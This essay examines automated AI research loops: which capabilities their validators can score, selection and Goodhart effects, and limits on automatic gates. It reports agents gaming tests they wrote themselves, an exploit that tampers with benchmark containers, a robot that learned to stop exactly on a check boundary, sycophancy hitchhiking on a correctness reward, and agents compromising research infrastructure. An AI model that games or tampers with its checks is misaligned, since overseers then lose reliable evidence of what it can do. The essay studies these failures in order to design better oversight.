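# Which capabilities an automated research loop improves first, and which it neglects

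## How an automated research loop works and what its validators can check

In an automated research loop, AI systems propose, carry out and score changes to AI systems, and the changes with the best scores are kept. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing share of their research this way. *Technical primer* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure, carry out experiments and, in some projects, test their own ideas. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a repeating cycle. It reads files or a program's output, chooses an action, receives the result, and continues until it meets a stopping condition.

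In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber later described a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers posted since 2024 and concluded that parts of the self-improvement process have become ordinary engineering.

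In recursive self-improvement, the improved system does the next round of research with little or no human work. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (2026) sets the threshold at a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for a system that also rewrites the criteria by which it judges improvement. A company could therefore reach Anthropic's threshold with a loop whose results are still judged by a fixed, outside test.

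An automated research loop selects for what it can score, so it may improve some capabilities and leave others roughly where they were. Whether that happens depends first on what the loop does in each iteration and how well it judges the result.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent has a short program that trains a small language model, a single graphics processor to run it on, and the instruction to make the trained model better at predicting text. Its score is the loss, a figure that falls as the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. For a text of N tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one),

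L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to token xᵢ after processing the tokens before it. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

In each turn of the loop, an agent proposes a change to a training program, tests it, and keeps it only if the score improves. Suppose the unedited program reaches a loss of 3.30 after ten minutes of training. The agent reads the code and the log of earlier attempts and proposes a longer warm-up, the period at the start of training when the size of each adjustment gradually increases. It edits the code, trains a new model for ten minutes, and measures the loss on text not used in training. The loss falls to 3.27, so the edited program becomes the starting point for the next attempt. If the loss had risen to 3.31, the agent would have restored the old version and logged the failure.

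Even at this scale, the score is meaningful only under certain conditions. The training time must stay fixed at ten minutes, or the agent can lower the loss simply by training for longer. The agent must not be able to edit the scoring code or copy the test text into the training data. Scores from two runs of an identical program, started from different random numbers, might differ by 0.01, so the loop should either require a change to beat the record by some margin or repeat the run before accepting it. And because the agent consults the same test text at every turn, that text gradually stops being a fair test. Someone therefore has to set aside more text as a held-out test, which the loop neither sees nor optimises for.

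The advantage of this arrangement is volume. One processor completes 144 turns in a day and a hundred processors complete 14,400, and nobody needs to look at any of them. This loop uses the loss figure as its validator, the means of judging a proposed change. Other loops use a test suite, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule), a proof checker, another model acting as judge, or a person.

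The same figure also shows how narrow a validator can be. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from large amounts of text. But pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which rewards teach the model to solve science problems, write code, and be a helpful and honest assistant. The agent with the ten-minute script could therefore work for a year without logging any evidence of whether the finished assistant tells the truth.

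### What the loop changes, and who checks it

The small example ends in new weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Loops that change weights often train the model on its own output. For example, a model attempts many mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and the next round of training reinforces the correct attempts. In self-play, one copy of the model also writes the problems for another copy to solve. Both gains and errors persist because they are stored in the weights. Chen and colleagues observe that such loops pass on bias as efficiently as capability, and that they tend to collapse unless their designers control what enters the training data and tie the reward to something outside the model.

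Other loops edit the harness instead of the model's weights. The harness is everything around the model that turns it into an agent: its instructions, tool definitions, stored memories, library of reusable skills, and the code that controls what runs and when. For example, an agent that keeps submitting broken programs might add a step that runs the tests first. Because people can read and edit a harness, this is the most concrete form of a system rewriting itself. The changes also accumulate from one job to the next, whereas an agent that only revises a draft answer loses the benefit when the job ends.

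A company's research process is much looser than either. It consists of many partial loops, some fully automatic, joined by people who decide what to work on and which results to believe. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, shows how one of these inner loops can contribute to the whole process. A language model writes candidate programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The system found faster code for matrix multiplication, the basic operation of neural networks, and better schedules for data centres, and Google used the results in the infrastructure on which it builds AI.

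Chen and colleagues also sort loops by who validates the changes. In some loops, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic signal selects the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed describe the second arrangement. This is limited evidence about the leading companies, because the survey covers only published work, and the companies with the most advanced loops choose what to publish.

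### How far automation had gone by autumn 2026

The best evidence about the companies themselves comes from their own figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, posted on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent running) for every human workday. Before June, the ratio had been below one. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computation a day at the company's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures measure input rather than completed research, and three agents running for a day may do less work than one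 researcher.

Anthropic tried instead to measure the share of the work that AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes three quantities for public reporting: how much of AI research and development AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates computing power. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI policy research group GovAI, reports that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Agents under closer supervision presumably did much of the rest, since by May Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its systems, according to the Anthropic essay that Chen and colleagues cite.

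OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is more useful for judging what gets automated first. It uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent output grew in every category between January and August, with technical help and the monitoring of training runs joining research code as notable uses. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction. That last finding calls for some caution because OpenAI counted tokens, and a decision that redirects a team for six months may take up one page while the code that follows takes up thousands. But the company also states that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and the AI Security Institute described the industry the same way at the end of November.

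Agents also needed help with tasks they completed. In the six months before the September post, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI computed its success rates only on tasks for which an automatic classifier could find a ground-truth outcome. It excluded uncertain cases, so the published rates don't measure how agents perform on research that can't be checked this way.

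OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up from 18 November, describes how uneven agents' performance remains. Udinmwen (2026) reports its main numbers in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*: agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a trained model efficiently. Inference code is about as easy to test for correctness and speed as anything in the field, so the failure rate shows that a clear test does not make a task easy, and at most gives a loop a measure to improve against.

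### What makes a capability checkable

The word "verifiable" covers at least five properties of a task, though people often use it as if it meant only one. A task can do well on some of these properties and badly on others.

The first is whether a task can be well specified, meaning that its goal and success test are fixed before the work starts. "Reach a loss below 3.2 in ten minutes" is well specified, unlike "find a promising research direction."

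Comparing a final answer with an answer key takes almost no work, but marking each step of the reasoning takes a great deal, because people have to do the marking at first. However, answers that were right by luck pass a check of the final answer alone, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that step-by-step marking trains better models.

Slow validation limits a loop, and more spending cannot fully make up for it. An agent that gets a result every ten minutes can make about 52,000 successive attempts in a year, each building on the last, but only four if each result takes three months. Running many attempts in parallel widens the search, but new attempts still cannot build on results that have not arrived.

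Reliability is the chance that the verdict is right, and the kind of error matters as much as the rate. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority of three verdicts is right about 78% of the time and a majority of eleven about 92%, so a loop can increase reliability by repeating the judgment. But if the judge always makes the same mistake on the same kind of case, eleven verdicts are no more reliable than one.

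The last question is whether the check is safe to run. A ten-minute training script obviously is, but safety becomes less obvious as agents grow more capable. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which its models trained after discovering that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. Better containment could reduce that kind of danger, but it doesn't help in cases where the danger is the outcome the check is supposed to reveal.

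Chen and colleagues rank validators mainly by reliability, in four levels. Formal verifiers are at the top. They include proof checkers, which are programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows. They are sound by construction, so a loop can run against one indefinitely without accepting a false proof. However, a proof checker checks only the theorem as written, and a person must still judge whether it captures what the researcher meant. Execution feedback from tests, compilers and benchmarks is the next level down. It is reliable but incomplete, since a program may pass every test and still fail on an input nobody thought of.

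The next level down consists of learned judges, which are either models trained to predict human ratings or general language models instructed to grade. Early work found that these judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own output. These are repeating errors. The lowest level consists of a model's own signals, such as its confidence or the agreement among its several answers to one question. These signals require almost no resources but are the easiest to game, and a reward tied to confidence will reinforce the mistakes the model is most certain about.

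The survey includes an experiment at that lowest level, the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and the later rounds mostly reworded the earlier ones. A single verification step in the third round was enough for the models to start adding new information again.

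The most reliable validators in the ranking cover the fewest tasks. A proof checker cannot assess whether an experiment was worth running, while a model's confidence can be elicited on any question. Chen and colleagues observe that the loops with the strongest demonstrated self-improvement use validators near the top of the ranking, but they call this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". Their caution is right, because code and mathematics have the best validators but have also attracted a great deal of money and effort, and a survey of published papers cannot separate the two influences.

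### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Human judgment has no fixed place in this ranking because its reliability varies so much with the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, building on earlier work by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Competent experts may disagree about a fuzzy task, such as judging what a research paper implies, because it has no clear criteria.

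A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell at a glance whether a photograph contains a bus, though nobody can write down a complete rule for doing so. Hard-to-supervise tasks are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. On these tasks, approval does not show correctness, and asking more people does not help if they share the error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled. This mistaken belief was widespread among experts until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and then special relativity in 1905 dislodged it.

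The example also shows that science can do well despite poor individual judgment, provided that someone can run the experiment that exposes the error. This correction works better in physics, where hypotheses are comparatively easy to test and researchers tend to find their mistakes, than in psychology.

Bowkis and colleagues apply the distinction to two branches of AI research. Capabilities research, which tries to make models more able, mostly targets things that are easy to measure. Researchers train a model, run the benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment research tries to make models act as people intend, including when nobody is checking. Its true measure would be whether a deployed model takes harmful actions against those intentions. Researchers cannot wait for that, so they use proxies, such as testing behaviour in artificial scenarios, looking for signs of deception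 in a model's internal activity, or trying a technique on a weaker and safer model. Running one of these tests can be fairly crisp, but deciding what the results imply about a more capable model in real use is fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues think this judgement is often hard to supervise, so they fear that automated alignment research could produce convincing but misleading safety assessments.

The boundary between what validators can and cannot check is less clear in practice than in theory. Automated red-teaming, in which agents attack a model to find its weaknesses, depends on judgment even though each attack seems to either work or fail. Someone has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. A loop that automates the attacks also automates those choices.

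### Checks that are unsafe to run

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the AI Security Institute's alignment team, Griffin (2026) argues that even if human judgment were excellent, there would often be a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. A drug developer could learn the most by giving patients the full dose at once and seeing who survives, but if the drug fails, the developer finds out only after patients have died. Experiments in a petri dish endanger no one but may not predict what the drug does in a human body. Most fields work between these extremes, and what matters is how direct their feedback can be at an acceptable risk.

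Griffin claims that the feedback used in capabilities research does little harm. It may be hard to judge a research idea in isolation, but its effect, if any, eventually shows up in benchmark results, and commercial usefulness eventually shows up in profit. This feedback may be slow and sparse, and the more direct versions carry financial and legal risk, but a company can try something, lose some money and try again. Griffin does not claim that automating this research is safe, since the resulting system may be misaligned.

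Alignment of very capable systems may have no such middle ground. An end-to-end experiment would mean deploying a misaligned superintelligence, observing the catastrophe and then correcting the weights, but the catastrophe might leave nobody to correct them. The safe substitutes are suspect because a loop that optimises for human evaluators' approval will produce research that looks good to them, whether or not it is sound. Griffin's crux is therefore whether anyone can find alignment tasks whose feedback is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. If not, automated alignment research could fall behind even where the underlying problem has a solution.

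The argument covers less of alignment research than its starkest case might suggest. Researchers can plant a flaw in a small model and check directly and safely whether an auditing method finds it. The argument applies fully to the last inference, from success on planted flaws in small models to the safety of a large model whose flaws nobody planted. The size of the gap between the safe tests and the real outcome is an empirical question, but Griffin presents the note as mostly a distillation of others' work and offers no measurements.

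### Five capabilities on the five properties

Five capabilities that matter to the course of automated research differ on the five properties. Research speed is how quickly a system completes well-specified research tasks. Research judgment is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its use of that knowledge. Honesty means not asserting what one believes false and not hiding what one does not know. It differs from accuracy because an honest model can be mistaken. Oversight skills are the abilities needed to keep AI under informed human supervision: checking AI work, finding flaws in models and judging evidence of safety.

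Several of these capabilities have one part that is easy to check and another that is hard. A validator can easily test whether a model names the company that trained it, but not what the model does with that information. A test of honesty is clear when the tester has good evidence of what the model believes, and otherwise tends to become a test of accuracy. The difference is greatest for oversight, where finding a planted error has an answer key, but judging that a new system is safe may have none until the system is in use. The ratings are judgments based on the definitions, and no one has measured these capabilities on a common scale.

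| Capability | Clarity of criterion | Cost per check | Delay before the answer | Reliability of the verdict | Safety of running the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed | High: time or computation needed to reach a fixed score | Low for small runs, very high for full-size training | Minutes to days; months at full size | High for the stated score, lower as a sign of general progress | High, if the agents stay contained |
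| Research judgment | Low: experts disagree about which problems matter | High: a fair test means pursuing the rival ideas too | Weeks to years | Low to moderate | Mostly high |
| Situational awareness | High for facts about the model, low for how it uses them | Low | Seconds to minutes | Moderate: a model may know more than its answers show | High |
| Honesty | High where the model's belief is known, low elsewhere | Low for question sets, high for audits of long pieces of work | Seconds to days | Moderate: easy to confuse with accuracy | High in ordinary tests, low where only a real high-stakes situation would settle the matter |
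| Oversight skills | High for planted flaws, low for judgments of overall safety | Moderate to high | Hours for planted flaws; possibly not until deployment for overall safety | Moderate for planted flaws, low for overall safety | High for planted flaws, low for the final outcome |

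## Why a loop improves what its validators score

If validators can score some capabilities cheaply and others hardly at all, an automated research loop should improve them at different rates. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. The loop keeps the changes that score higher.
2. Cheap validators allow more rounds of selection than expensive ones.
3. An unscored capability improves only as far as it correlates with the score.
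4. Validators score the capabilities that safety depends on poorly or not at all.

The claims about selection, cost and correlation would explain lopsided progress in any field that relies on measurement. Such progress would be dangerous if the claim about safety is also true, which depends on what people have managed to measure so far.

### Picking the best of N

Suppose a loop generates N candidate changes to a model, scores each one and keeps the winner. The candidates also differ in some trait that the score leaves out, such as readiness to admit uncertainty. Assume that score and trait are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and the average amount of the trait rises or falls in a straight line with the score. Let Z be a candidate's score, counted in standard deviations from the average. The candidate's trait then differs from the average by

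σ(ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) W),

where σ is the trait's standard deviation, ρ is its correlation with the score, and W is random variation unrelated to the score. Selection acts only on Z, so W averages zero in the winner, and the expected gain in the trait is

gain = ρ × σ × m(N).

Here m(N) is the expected value of the largest of N independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (a standard normal). It is 0.56 for N = 2 and about 2.51 for N = 100.

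| Kind of capability | Example correlation with the score | Gain from the best of 100, in standard deviations | Gain from the best of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 0.9 | 2.26 | 0.51 |
| By-product | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.28 |
| Neglected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eroded | −0.3 | −0.75 | −0.17 |

A targeted capability is one the score was built to measure. A by-product capability improves because changes that raise the score tend to improve that capability too. A neglected capability drifts at random, and an eroded one gets worse as the score rises, though nobody intends it. A capability can change class when someone changes the validator.

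The formula covers a single round, and the gain depends on variation among the candidates. If no candidate ever admits uncertainty, σ is zero and selection cannot make admitting it more common. Later rounds start from the winner, whose descendants may vary in other ways, so multiplying the gain by the number of rounds gives an unreliable estimate of the total.

A rising score may also be due entirely to luck. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate what happens when none of a loop's proposals changes true performance. The loop scores its starting system and 99 proposals with some random error, and accepts each proposal that beats the highest score so far. On average, it accepts 4.2 of them. If the errors are normal and independent, the reported score rises by an average of 2.51 standard deviations of the measurement error. A test that wasn't used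 to select proposals would show an average gain of zero.

### The price of a check

With $1,000, a team can run 100 checks at $10 each or two at $500. If the $500 check measures the goal perfectly, using it to pick the better of two candidates improves the goal by 0.56 standard deviations on average. The $10 check does equally well if its correlation with the goal is only about 0.22, because it can choose among 100 candidates. A careful team with a fixed budget therefore has good reason to rely on a mediocre proxy.

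AI companies have larger budgets, however. A company that spends $50,000 can run the expensive check 100 times, and the difference disappears. Better checks also become more worthwhile once a loop is large, because adding candidates has diminishing returns. Going from two candidates to ten raises the expected maximum by 0.97, but going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.73.

Companies do pay for costly evaluation. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks for OpenAI from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes a broader shift from multiple-choice science questions towards tests such as OpenAI's GDPval, which consists of samples of professional work. Companies also have revenue as a guide.

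A loop can also combine checks that take little compute with checks that take more. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a self-improving system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues added a model that reviews code in a single query to a loop that already had a full test suite. The search reached a higher pass rate than the best earlier method and used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens.

This objection considerably weakens the cost premise for capabilities whose failures customers notice, but less so for those whose failures stay hidden or appear late. Revenue is also a proxy, since customers may pay for an assistant that flatters them. Expert review is imperfect too. Screening by the 93 developers led to the removal of 68.3% of the SWE-bench tasks, but a year later 26 of the 500 tasks chosen from the rest still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

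### Traits that the reward never mentions

Training rarely consists of picking one winner. In reinforcement learning, each update raises the probability of outputs that earned a high reward and lowers the probability of others. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived what this does to a trait that the reward leaves out:

change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + E[w × Δs].

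Here s is the amount of the trait in an output, and w is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to become more common. The last term covers changes in how much of the trait the same output has, which may occur when the trait is measured inside the network. That term is zero for a property of the text alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. George Price published the same equation in 1970 to describe natural selection.

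Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Prompts included a hint, such as another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, showed almost no such effect. The summed covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

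Training rewarded only correct answers, and the reward contained no error. The model still learned to defer when following the hint correlated with being right. The same reward produced either a sycophantic model or an independent one, depending on a detail of the training data.

In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features inside a somewhat larger model during 20 updates on word problems. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally grew, and those that correlated negatively generally shrank. Both groups levelled off after three to five updates, while the share of correct answers kept rising. A feature's early correlation with reward therefore predicts the direction of its change better than the eventual size. The equation accounts for changes between two known versions of a model, but it cannot forecast a whole training run without further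 assumptions. The models in both experiments were far smaller than commercial ones.

The best objection to the correlation premise is that, even if all of this is true, the correlations may be high. General ability may transfer so widely that few capabilities are neglected. If most useful skills correlate with the score at 0.5, each gets more than half the gain of the target without any extra work. Iacob and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Nine in ten of the edits their system accepted changed components shared by the coding agent and the reviewing agent, so one good edit tended to improve both.

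Gains from other loops have transferred less. Chen, Zhu and Zheng collected 24 studies whose own experiments showed gains that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. In one, a coding agent called the Mendel Gödel Machine improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks used for selection, but gained 10.0 and 13.3 percentage points on two other coding benchmarks. In another, a system for evolving agent harnesses, run without its safeguards against overfitting, reached the highest development score of any version tested, 92.8, but its average on unfamiliar tasks stayed within a point of the unevolved harness's. These tests mostly measure transfer between similar tasks, such as one kind of programming and another. Programming and honesty are less alike, and the hint experiment shows that a disposition can worsen while the scored skill improves.

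### Workers with several tasks

Economists have studied this problem in how workers are paid. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the exam at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Similarly, a factory worker who is paid a fixed amount per item may make more items of lower quality or neglect the upkeep of a shared machine.

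In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays a wage that rises with the results it can measure. The main case assumes that the worker's cost depends only on total effort, so a larger reward for one task draws effort away from the rest. They showed that the case for rewarding a task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure. Sometimes the employer does best to pay a flat wage, even when it can measure one task well.

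A loop cannot adopt a flat wage, because it would then stop selecting, but another of their remedies is easier to apply. They found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to someone else. An AI company might similarly let a loop optimise training code as hard as possible but keep the model that reviews safety evidence out of that loop.

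Wang and Huang (2026) applied the theory to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their agent divides limited effort among many dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goals, drives the agent's behaviour. A scored dimension receives the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is its weight in the evaluation and w is its true importance. An unscored dimension receives only (1 − λ)w.

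If two dimensions are equally important but the evaluation covers only one, with r = w = 1 and λ = 0.5, their weights are 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the scored dimension and 20% on the other, although an even split would be best. The unscored dimension gets less effort than it ideally should, but it can still improve in absolute terms. If the agent's total effort quadruples, that dimension gets more effort than an even split of the original total would have given it.

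Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation falls behind as agents acquire tools, because tools can interact in pairs. If each tool and each pair adds one dimension of quality, ten tools give 55 dimensions and a hundred give 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with ten tools and 10% with a hundred. This count is pessimistic, since many of the interactions may hardly matter and one end-to-end test can catch a failure in any of several hundred, though it would not show which interaction failed.

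Whether an unscored capability gets worse depends on how it relates to the scored one. In the economic literature reviewed in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), two tasks are substitutes when effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements when it makes it easier. Unscored substitutes may get worse. For example, an agent under pressure to finish quickly has less time to document what it did. Unscored complements tend to improve along with the scored capability, as when learning to write code also makes a model better at reviewing it.

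### How a score and its goal come apart

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to fail when it is optimized. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both describe four versions of the law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

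Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The selected players are better than average, but worse than their height would suggest. The selection formula already includes this effect, because with a correlation of 0.5 the actual gain is half what the score would suggest.

Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. Strong selection can reach a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, and assuming normality hides this. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. With normal errors, the case that the gains in the table above belong to, selecting on the measure does little harm. But if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and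 the goal correlate negatively among the top scorers. A loop that compares thousands of candidates may therefore do worse than one that compares ten.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal share a cause but neither affects the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model trained to predict human ratings. Because informative answers tend to be long, the model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Choosing answers by those scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

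Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that manipulates the proxy. The 2022 study left it out because its models were not capable enough, but that exclusion no longer makes sense for coding agents. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three leading agent benchmarks without solving any task. It worked because the official verifiers ran their tests in a container that the agent or its code could modify, and relied on the output. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes deliberate reward-seeking more likely.

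### What an automatic gate can guarantee

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no fully automatic gate can, in general, accept every real improvement and nothing else. They treat an agent as a program and a gate as a procedure that always finishes and answers yes or no. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

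For any given gate, the proof constructs a program that the gate misjudges. Suppose the current agent outputs 0 on some input, and the goal is an agent that outputs 1. The candidate program contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the candidate's own code. It then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if the gate rejects, so the gate either accepts a useless change or rejects a real improvement. A gate that uses randomness still cannot be right at least two times in three on every candidate. Hiding the gate's code makes a program it misjudges harder to find, but one still exists.

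Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is classical and that the result is close to a known theorem about the limits of program analysis. The result also describes the worst case, and a loop can work well for years without encountering such a program. A gate can provide either guarantee alone. For example, a gate that demands a proof of improvement never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

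Both guarantees hold again if the designer limits the running time of each test and the number of proposals, as practical loops do. They then apply only to the time-limited score, which allows a simpler failure in which the score rises while the agent loses abilities. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough at one task but unable to do one of the remaining slow ones. After five updates, the agent scores 5 but can solve only five tasks. The gate measured the score correctly every time, and no agent tried to deceive it. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

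The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person. This leads to the best objection to the selection premise, which is that people still choose the targets, at OpenAI and across the industry. If researchers notice that a model has become sycophantic, they can stop the loop, change the reward and start again.

"Keeps what scores higher" therefore describes the inner loops better than it describes a company. But people can intervene only if they notice the problem, and those who supervise thousands of experiments learn about most of the experiments through scores. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics loop that accepted a new skill only after it passed replays, trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. Humans repaired the loop's harness about twice for every skill it accepted. Even so, no attempt at the target task succeeded in 123 rounds. The test of whether the robot had reached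 an object used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on it.

### Loops that write their own tests

Human attention becomes scarcer if agents also write the tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model edited both the program and the tests used to judge it. The researchers measured real performance separately, in games that the model never saw.

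In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, but 15 of the 35 programs played worse than random button-pressing. GPT-5.5 gave its Pong program a perfect score, though the program finished at −21, the lowest possible result. Some models never found a working strategy, while others found one and removed it in later edits, as their tests changed to suit the new program.

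Stricter rules for the tests did not solve the problem. On the game Breakout, Guo and colleagues tried allowing only edits that strengthened the tests, and separately required each program to beat a trivial opponent. Under each rule, four of six models produced worse programs than they did with no rule. The researchers then added an outside audit that compared the new program with the old one in hidden games and returned only "accept" or "reject". All six models improved, and Gemini-3-Flash went from 7.9 points to 30.0. When the audit also returned its scores, five of the six did worse than when it returned only the verdict.

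When Guo and colleagues gave four models the same number of attempts under each condition, the models averaged 7.7 points without protection and 15.4 with the sealed audit. A gate that relied on the agent's own tests, but restored the previous version after a rejection, averaged 13.9, so much of the benefit in that comparison came from not overwriting good work. The audit also made a mistake in one run, accepting a program that did better in the hidden games but worse in the final measurement. Atari programs are also very different from an AI company's research code. The experiment does show clearly that a program can score almost perfectly on tests the agent wrote itself and still fail completely.

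Published claims of recursive self-improvement often lack the evidence that would rule out such failures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. About 90% reported a test beyond the tasks used in development, but only 60% used tasks that had played no part in selection, and 22% checked the results of two or more complete reruns. An AI assistant did most of the classifying. In a random sample that humans checked, the figures were lower, at 45% for unused tasks and 14% for reruns. A gain reported without these checks may be real, but readers cannot tell whether it came from skill or lucky selection.

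Even unused tasks may not help if the same judge scores them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that the reported gain includes any bias shared by the development judge and the final judge, however many new questions the final test contains. They cite a self-play experiment in which the model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while hidden accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

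### Building validators for what goes unscored

A practical objection to the safety premise is that people can build new validators, and AI can help. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a system that writes a test for an agent's task before any attempt is made. It gives the model a description of the evidence the test will receive, a library of professional rules that task descriptions leave out, and instructions for writing tests that are neither too strict nor too loose.

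Zhang and colleagues compared the generated tests' verdicts with official ones using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Veritas reached 0.79 on customer-service tasks in banking and air travel, 0.72 on software repairs, 0.55 on scientific computing and 0.47 on difficult command-line work. With the same model, it beat all seven ordinary agent harnesses on these four benchmarks. Most of its errors were rejections of good work, and on the command-line tasks it accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Being too strict is less dangerous than being too lenient, because a strict test rejects some real improvements but lets through fewer false ones. They have not yet tried the generated tests inside a self-improvement loop.

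Better statistics can make existing validators more reliable. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) presents REUSE, a rule for accepting changes when a loop uses the same test set repeatedly. If the user sets an error rate of 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that every change accepted during the run improves average performance on the kind of task the test set represents. REUSE accounts for luck and overuse of the test, but it doesn't change what the test measures.

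The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves the evaluator as well as the agent. Evaluators stay fixed for a period, and a challenger replaces the current one only if it does better on real examples with known answers. After a replacement, the system deletes every score the old evaluator gave. Iacob and colleagues applied the method to writing research papers, a task with no simple test. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers from a writer trained this way, compared with 21.8% for a writer trained against a fixed evaluator at a similar search budget. This is evidence of progress by the reviewers' standards, but it doesn't establish whether the papers contained better science, particularly as one of the four reviewers came from the same system.

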